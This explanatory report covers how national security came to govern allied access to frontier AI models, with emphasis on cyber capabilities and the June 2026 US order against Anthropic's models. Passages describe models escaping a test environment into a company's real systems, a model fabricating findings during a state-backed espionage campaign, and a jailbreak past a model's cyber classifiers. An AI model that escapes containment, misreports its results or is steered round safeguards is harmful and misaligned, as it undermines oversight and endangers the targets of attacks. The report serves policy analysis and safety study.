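# Restrictions on allied access to frontier AI: how national security came to decide who may use the most capable models

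## What can a government withhold from an ally, and what does securitisation mean?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean that one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, translating a contract or hunting for security holes in a network. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, and the rest of the world uses them as customers. The two governments can therefore decide who else gets to use them, including allies. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two models made by the American company Anthropic.

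"Frontier" is a relative term, so a model that leads in January may be well down the rankings by autumn without having changed. A near-frontier model is some months behind the most capable one. It may be an older closed model or a recent open-weight model, which anyone can download. An ally that loses access to frontier models still has near-frontier ones, so much of the argument over access is about how much being those months behind matters.

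### Why most states are customers

About 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is in the United States and China, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Companies in the same two countries made virtually all of the top-ranked models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a broader count of "notable" models released in 2025: 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. (The research group Epoch AI picks these by hand, and a model can qualify through citations or historical interest, so South Korea's five are not five frontier models.)

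Cost explains much of this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, which would put the largest runs above a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A rich state could find that money once, but it would have to find more the following year and would still lack the know-how that the leading laboratories have built up.

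Woodward and Rogoyski call the two countries that host frontier developers "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Producer states also depend on others, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. But their dependence on Taiwan does not give Canada or New Zealand a frontier model.

Many dependent states are trying to change their position. CNAS (2026) counted 16 governments backing "sovereign AI" projects in 2023, and 67 countries plus the European Union by mid-2026. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. What most of these states can realistically reach is inference sovereignty, the ability to run capable models on infrastructure under national control without having trained them. ("Inference" is the trade's word for running a finished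 model.)

### What there is to withhold

"Access to AI" lumps together several quite different things, and an ally can lose one of them while keeping the rest.

Withholding chips is the slowest way to restrict an ally's access to AI. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and Nvidia alone accounts for over 60 percent of global AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI. The US government can therefore stop a sale by refusing a licence. A refusal blocks future shipments, but chips already in a data centre keep working, so the buyer feels the loss over months and years as its hardware ages. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a framework that gave eighteen close allies preferential access and capped the computing power that most other countries, including some American allies, could import. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its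 main obligations took effect.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, so allies have no copy that could be taken away. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can cut off access to them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe such releases as one-directional, because a company can later open a closed model but cannot close an open one. A producer state can therefore only stop future releases. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could do this to the countries that now rely on its open-weight models.

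Most foreign users have neither chips nor weights, only hosted access, which means they use a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can end this access at any time, and a government can order it to do so. This is the fastest way for a government to withhold AI from an ally. The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic its order on 12 June 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company had shut off both models for every customer by the next day. Businesses that reached the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on the model's maker and the platforms could not prevent the shutdown. Customers who had spread their work over two cloud companies were not protected if both served the same model.

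Some users need more than the public version of a model. A request to find a flaw in a piece of software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker, so safeguards that stop attackers also obstruct owners. Developers have responded by offering vetted defenders versions with fewer cyber safeguards, or special tiers of access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing as examples. An organisation or state approved to use a model that is closed to others is called a trusted partner. The developer, increasingly with government involvement, controls this access and can quickly withdraw it from one partner without affecting the others. A bank in an allied country could keep its ordinary chatbot but lose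 the tool its security team relies on. RUSI also reports complaints from some security researchers that they do not understand what type of access they have received.

The last item is early access for government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), who examine a model before release to find out what dangerous things it can do. Withholding this access takes no order and may leave no trace, since the developer can simply not send the next model. The ally's computers all keep working, but it loses warning of what attackers may soon be able to do and time to prepare.

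The United States has begun to formalise its own early access to frontier models. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order applies to models whose cyber abilities cross a threshold, and the process for setting that threshold is classified. An allied institute would presumably count among the "other trusted partners". If so, it could get a model as much as a month after Washington, even when relations are excellent.

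### How an export control works

An export control is a rule against sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without permission. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to sell abroad looks up its product on BIS's list of controlled items, then checks the destination, because the same chip may need a licence for one country but not another. It also has to check who the end user is and what they will do with the product. A sale to a buyer with military ties can require a licence even if other sales of that product to the same country do not. If a licence is needed, the company applies to BIS, which can approve the application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it.

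All of that rests on rules that a company can read beforehand. BIS also has a shortcut, the is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The June order took this form. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, it required a licence before any export of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Such a rule can reach people who never leave America, through the idea of a deemed export: the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. (Whether merely using a hosted model counts as an export is a harder question.)

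Western governments designed these controls for use against rivals. During the Cold War they coordinated restrictions on the Soviet bloc through a committee, COCOM, whose successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, still deals with dual-use goods. Allies sat on the committee and helped draw up the lists of restricted goods. They have become subject to such restrictions themselves more recently.

### What the Five Eyes share

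The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of the 1946 UKUSA agreement between British and American codebreakers, which the other three countries later joined. The members mainly cooperate on signals intelligence. They share the foreign communications they intercept, the decrypted and translated results, and much of the technique. They now also cooperate on other intelligence work and cyber security, and they probably trust one another with secrets more than any other group of states does.

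Sharing intelligence does not give allies a right to buy American technology. The 1946 agreement binds governments and their agencies on the handling of intelligence. Neither it nor any later Five Eyes treaty obliges an American company to sell commercial technology to an Australian one, or Washington to allow the sale. American export rules have often treated the other four members generously, but Washington can change those rules alone. A British intelligence officer may therefore be allowed to read American intercepts but, as a foreign national, be barred from using an American chatbot.

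### Securitisation

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a grave threat and so moving it from ordinary politics to exceptional measures. The theory comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who published *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* in 1998. They belonged to the Copenhagen School and argued against treating security as a measurable fact about the world.

Their alternative starts from the observation that saying something can be an act as well as a description. Saying "I do" at a wedding makes a marriage. In the same way, calling something a security threat is a bid for permission to act outside the usual rules. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the book, explains how this works. A speaker, normally a minister or someone else with influence, names a thing under threat, which the book calls the referent object. This is often the state,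 but it can be an economy, a national identity or an animal species. An audience, whether the public or a small elite, has to accept the claim before the speaker can use an exceptional measure, such as suspending a right or taking a special power. If the audience doesn't accept it, the speaker has only made a "securitising move", and politics continues as before.

The book sorts issues into those outside politics, those that governments handle through normal policy and public argument, and those that have undergone "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". An issue can move between these categories in either direction, and how dangerous it is does not determine its category. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example that traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, yet only terrorism has led to mass surveillance and wars.

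Calling an issue "securitised" does not imply that the threat is fake. The Copenhagen School generally preferred issues to return to normal politics, but some critics have replied that certain dangers, including climate change, deserve emergency treatment. RUSI's commentary, which applies the theory to frontier AI, accepts that these models warrant some security attention but objects that a small group now decides who may use them, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

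The June order fits the theory in some respects. The speaker was the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, the thing under threat was the national security of the United States, and the measure was exceptional. The audience fits less well, because an is-informed letter goes to one company, which has to obey whether or not it finds the argument convincing. The threat is also a loose fit, since the original theory is about survival, and a flaw in one product's safeguards falls short of that. Stritzel (2007) observed that work on turning the idea into a full theory had only just begun. In a later strand, often called the Paris School, securitisation also happens through administrative routine, without a dramatic speech or an emergency. That version seems to describe vetting lists and testing queues better, while the Copenhagen version suits the June order.

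Ordinary safety regulation looks different. Under the European Union's AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. RUSI contrasts this with the American order of 2 June, because the European powers rest on a published statute and the American threshold is secret. Both governments want to look inside the models and may have good reasons, but a company in Europe can at least find out beforehand what the authorities may ask of it.

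Trade protection, by contrast, is meant to shield domestic producers from foreign competition. In January 2018 the United States put tariffs on imported washing machines after the American manufacturer Whirlpool complained about its South Korean rivals. South Korea is an ally, but nobody had to claim that America's survival was at stake to justify the tariffs. A ban on exporting a model instead deprives the domestic producer of foreign customers. Those customers may not care much about the distinction. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an entry in a database of government measures that affect commerce, classifies the June order as a non-tariff trade measure and rates it "certainly harmful".

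## Why do governments now treat advanced models as security assets?

Governments treat these models as security assets mostly because of hacking. A model that can write and repair software can also find its security flaws. In late 2025 the best models were doing routine work for human hackers, and by December 2026 they could break into a hardened test network on their own. Separately, the US government wants to stay ahead of China. Officials also mention biological weapons, though there is less public evidence for that risk.

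### An espionage campaign run mostly by a model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that went after roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. People picked the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

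Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The model's findings were often exaggerated and sometimes fabricated. For instance, some of the login details it reported did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The tools were mostly standard open-source ones. Independent analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski thought the attack was novel for its coordination and volume.

Nearly everything the public knows about this campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells the product the spies used and recommended it for cyber defence in its report on the campaign. Still, it would be odd for a company to invent a story about spies using its product.

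The attackers had only hosted access, so Anthropic could see what they were doing and close their accounts, which it did over about ten days. It could have done neither if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines. But the attackers got as far as they did by posing as security-firm employees testing defences, and a rule about who may use a model depends on the provider being able to tell who the user is.

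### What government testers have measured

Testers track models' hacking ability over time with a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into on its own. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise figures from one such test, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of the signals agency GCHQ, published in March 2026. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress through a realistic attack on a company. By early 2026 the best one completed nearly six times as many steps and got more than halfway, though none finished. A full attempt cost about £65. The models were bad at reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. Their activity was also conspicuous enough for defenders to spot fairly easily.

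Those figures were out of date within weeks. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of its most advanced model, had autonomously found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to a limited group of organisations so they could look for security holes first.

Some people thought this was a publicity stunt, according to RUSI, and they had a precedent. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because of worries about disinformation, though the model was weak by today's standards. Woodward and Rogoyski note that developers need enormous sums to train models, and that they mix announcements of small improvements with alarming ones about what their products might do. Developers' claims about the power of their own models therefore warrant some skepticism.

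Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no model to sell, though it relies on developers for access to theirs. When it tested Mythos Preview in April, the model became the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which targets the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI cautioned against reading much into that failure, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial part. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both simulations.

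OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, also completed The Last Ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. That makes it hard for developers to leave hacking out of an export version, so a rule aimed at hackers also affects people who use the same model for translation or accounting.

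The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tracks how fast models improve using a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete on its own with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 AISI had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would increase the horizon nearly sixfold in a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend as well. AISI calls such benchmarks inexact predictors because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

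### The December 2026 test

After April, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The builders did not deliberately leave a weak route for the model to find, as they had in earlier ranges, and they followed many of the defensive practices that experts recommend to real companies.

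The Zero Energy cyber range was expected to last a good while. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median times and costs of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest single run. AISI also found that the two models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, whereas earlier models had mainly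 applied known techniques.

The test conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
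- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.

So the result does not mean that a member of the public can use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a bank. The lack of safeguards in the test probably matters less to a security official than to an ordinary reader, since the official has to consider stolen weights, users who talk their way past safeguards, and approved users who get a more permissive version. The lack of defenders seems more serious, because the NCSC had found the models noisy in March and Zero Energy could not show whether they have become harder to detect. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test does not show how much further a model could have gone.

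OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber security, the top level on its own scale. A model can qualify if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, used challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the harder "Elite" class.

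When the US government cut off foreign users in June, it had the April results and reports from private companies, but none of these December results existed yet. According to CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*, those reports described abilities already available in older commercial models and in open and Chinese ones. The general case for worrying about frontier models was therefore much stronger than the case for acting against two of them that week, and the general case has grown stronger since.

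### What attackers have done so far

Real attacks have lagged behind what tests show models could do. In June the Five Eyes intelligence agencies warned that AI would transform hacking and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". In July Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator who now heads an industry group for sharing threat information, told CyberScoop that his members saw attackers working "faster and at a slightly bigger scale", but not the flood of attacks that analysts had predicted. By late September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen to match, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

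That has begun to change. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers had taken software designed to test a client's defences and used it against real victims. One such program was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. But the NCSC added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. It attributed the rise largely to free hacking software combined with cheap open models or with "illegal API resellers", who resell access to hosted models without permission.

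Sceptics are on firmest footing when they point out that most intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. When the British government wrote to business leaders about AI attacks in April, it recommended the same steps as for traditional ones, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. RUSI's commentary warns that a preoccupation with frontier models may draw attention away from these basics. Woodward and Rogoyski concluded in August that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". That fitted the attacks known at the time, but it is harder to maintain after December, when both Astra models got through a network whose builders had largely followed the advice, although the models had a head start.

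Officials reply that old weaknesses become more dangerous when attackers can find them all at once. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, warned in November of an unprecedented rise in incidents, because flaws that organisations had tolerated for years "can now be discovered and exploited at a scale that was once unimaginable". Martin also reports Horne's evidence in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026): big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in one month. Will Loucks, an official in the White House cyber office, made a similar point in July. The speed and volume of attacks are a threat even if the attacks become no cleverer, because defenders have to sort through alerts faster.

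The patching is also a sign of how useful the models are to defenders. Paul Chichester of the NCSC said in June that the British government was using them to find flaws that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, 2026). A government that sees a model as useful for defence has a reason to want it for its own defenders, as well as to keep it away from attackers. The NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to gain more for now, because they can use AI more freely than defenders can.

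Some of the year's most alarming incidents involved no foreign customers. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. In the best-known case, which a ban on foreign users would not have prevented, OpenAI's models got out of a supposedly isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as a failure of containment, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and had not sealed the test environment.

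### Keeping a lead over China

Donald Trump returned to office promising to free AI companies from regulation. On his first day he rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes how Mythos unsettled that position in the spring of 2026, and reports that the White House still saw beating China as an "existential priority". An official with that priority could support either expanding or restricting foreign access. Selling American models everywhere brings in money and makes other countries dependent on them, but it also gives rivals more chances to copy them.

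One way to copy a model is distillation. A company sends a very large number of questions to a strong model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The second model can pick up a good part of the first one's skill for much less than the first one cost to develop. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The security worry is that a rival can do it too, even when the weights are private, because distillation needs only hosted access.

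OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused. Distillation works, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of China's progress came from it and how much from the skill of Chinese engineers. Those engineers also need chips and a decent model of their own to start from. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the related fear of outright theft in June, when he wrote to the White House about "the risk of exfiltration of technology by our adversaries".

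Both fears involve allies because access can leak through them. US officials do not seem worried that a Canadian laboratory would itself distill Claude. The NCSC's remark about illegal resellers shows that hosted access does leak, but a reseller can operate from anywhere, including the United States. Checking customers more carefully would therefore address the problem more directly than restricting access by nationality.

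The restrictions protect only a short lead. In tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. In July 2026 CyberScoop reported that AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. "It's not like we're buying ourselves five to ten years on this," Daniel said. A few months could still be useful if software makers use them to fix the flaws that the newest models find.

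### Biological weapons

The other danger that officials cite is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. According to the International AI Safety Report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out for a user without expert training. That is a much weaker finding than 12 successes in 12 attempts. Testers can let a model attack a fake company, but they can't let anyone make a real pathogen to see whether the model's advice works. They rely instead on exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks, which don't establish whether a novice could get the materials and do the delicate physical work. There is also no known biological case comparable to the 2025 espionage campaign in hacking. A government may still reasonably act on this weaker evidence, since a single success could be catastrophic.

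### Has securitisation happened?

RUSI sees the renaming of the testing institutes as an early sign of securitisation. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, dropping its focus on bias and free speech to concentrate on cyber attacks, weapons and crime. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose mandate centres on national security and assessing rivals' models.

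The American renaming is more ambiguous, though. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented it as deregulation and complained that people had used national security as a guise for regulating AI. A year later he sent Anthropic the letter that cut off its foreign users on national security grounds. Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cyber security in the White House during Trump's first term, told CyberScoop that this shift was "an education" for officials who had at first wanted to remove every limit.

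Control over information about advanced models is better evidence than names that the US government treats them as security assets. Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the government's classified assessments of models with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's report that CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. The officials, who included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, were reportedly worried that models such as Mythos could be misused for cyber attacks or biological weapons. Some of their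 colleagues objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

In a letter published on 26 June, Senator Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported a role for the National Security Agency, but argued that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's public reports on Chinese models had warned businesses about security holes in DeepSeek's products.

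The halt did not last in its full form. On 23 July, about six weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The White House does not appear to have announced a reversal, so officials may have lifted the instruction quietly or made an exception. An exception would make sense, since the assessment found the Chinese model behind the leading American ones, which is the kind of finding Budd wanted the world to see. A public CAISI report on the dangers of a new American model would be better evidence that the restriction has gone.

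Securitisation in the United States is far advanced but incomplete. It has involved an emergency order to one company, a secret threshold and at least a temporary halt to public findings. However, a senator from the president's own party could still object in public, and some publication resumed.

Britain has adopted the language of national security but has not taken comparable measures. The head of GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler, spoke in May of algorithms being "weaponised", according to Futurescot. Yet AISI published the Zero Energy results, including its own setup error. The NCSC responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

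## What happened when the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026?

The American ban on foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lasted eighteen days. It formally applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic's American customers lost both models too. When the models came back, American organisations got the more dangerous one first.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic launched the pair, which share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, checked each exchange for signs of misuse. If a request seemed to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and reported that they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

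Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards. Only members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software, could use it. It was an upgrade from Mythos Preview, the model that AISI had tested in April. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and it cost less than half as much. Officials and journalists often called either model "Mythos", so it is unclear which one some accounts of June's events refer to.

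Glasswing started with 12 American companies and then added about 40 more, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The US government later approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. Even so, the episode had reduced security officials' trust in Anthropic before Fable 5 reached the public.

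Before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private firms spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, or ways of getting round a model's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, the worst kind, which opens up a whole class of forbidden behaviour. However, Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a short testing window. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

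### From a phone call to a shutdown

The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. By Herrera and Nolan's account, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

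At about 1 p.m. on Friday, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic asked what the threat was and left the models up. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It imposed a worldwide licence requirement "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a 2018 export control law, though lawyers dispute whether it covers models that customers use over the internet.

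Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not describe the jailbreak or any incident in detail, which was one of Anthropic's complaints.

Because the order extended to deemed exports, it also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Reports differ on whether it covered green card holders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, said it did. But the letter used the term "foreign person", which in its usual legal meaning excludes permanent residents. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), counts only those Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents among the people a control on the weights would reach.

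Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. An account with an address in Ohio may belong to a French citizen, and each exchange with that person could have been an offence. By about 10 p.m. the company had switched off both models for everyone.

The government seems to have wanted the models taken offline for everyone. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The executive order of 2 June had given the government no power to block a release, but the Commerce Department already had the power to control exports, so the government used a restriction on foreigners to get the models withdrawn. If the official's account is right, shutting out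 allies was largely a side effect.

### Who lost access

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had offered Fable 5 through two of its services and Mythos 5 to existing Mythos Preview customers (AWS, 2026). On 12 June it withdrew both models for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. GitHub removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its programming assistant (GitHub, 2026). The older Claude models stayed available on AWS and Copilot.

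The practical loss was small for most customers. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, hardly long enough for a business to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 still worked.

Security teams lost more. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that defenders had only a limited time before attackers caught up (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google and Adobe, signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban. They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders though no real risk justified it.

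The cutoff also hurt allied governments. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that many close allies were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. It is unclear how many allies had moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, or whether any kept the older version. Anthropic announced that all its other models were unaffected, but Lutnick referred to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could cover both versions of Mythos.

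Just Security also found the timing awkward, because the administration had issued a memorandum on AI and national security only a week earlier, on 5 June. Under the memorandum, no company should be able to switch off an AI system that American forces depend on, yet the administration then made an American company cut off allied governments in much the same way.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

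David Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had recently stepped down as White House AI czar but still advised the administration. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, Sacks wrote, and "Dario refused." In his view, Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety, and a bypass that let people operate a cyber weapon was serious almost by definition.

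Current officials gave a similar account anonymously. One accused Anthropic of "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reported that the government had told the company this launch would be the first test of the new executive order. A White House official said in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

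Anthropic's account was much less alarming. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday night, described a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic thought it disproportionate to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people over this, and argued that the same standard would stop every developer from launching anything. People close to the company denied that it had refused to fix a problem.

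Both sides accepted that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. In an essay two days before the letter, Amodei had called for such a power, with outside testing and protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic objected to the evidence and to the lack of a proper process.

### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic has the stronger argument about what the jailbreak produced. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, the company conceded that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a fact missing from its first statement. But every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Several weaker models also found the same flaws.

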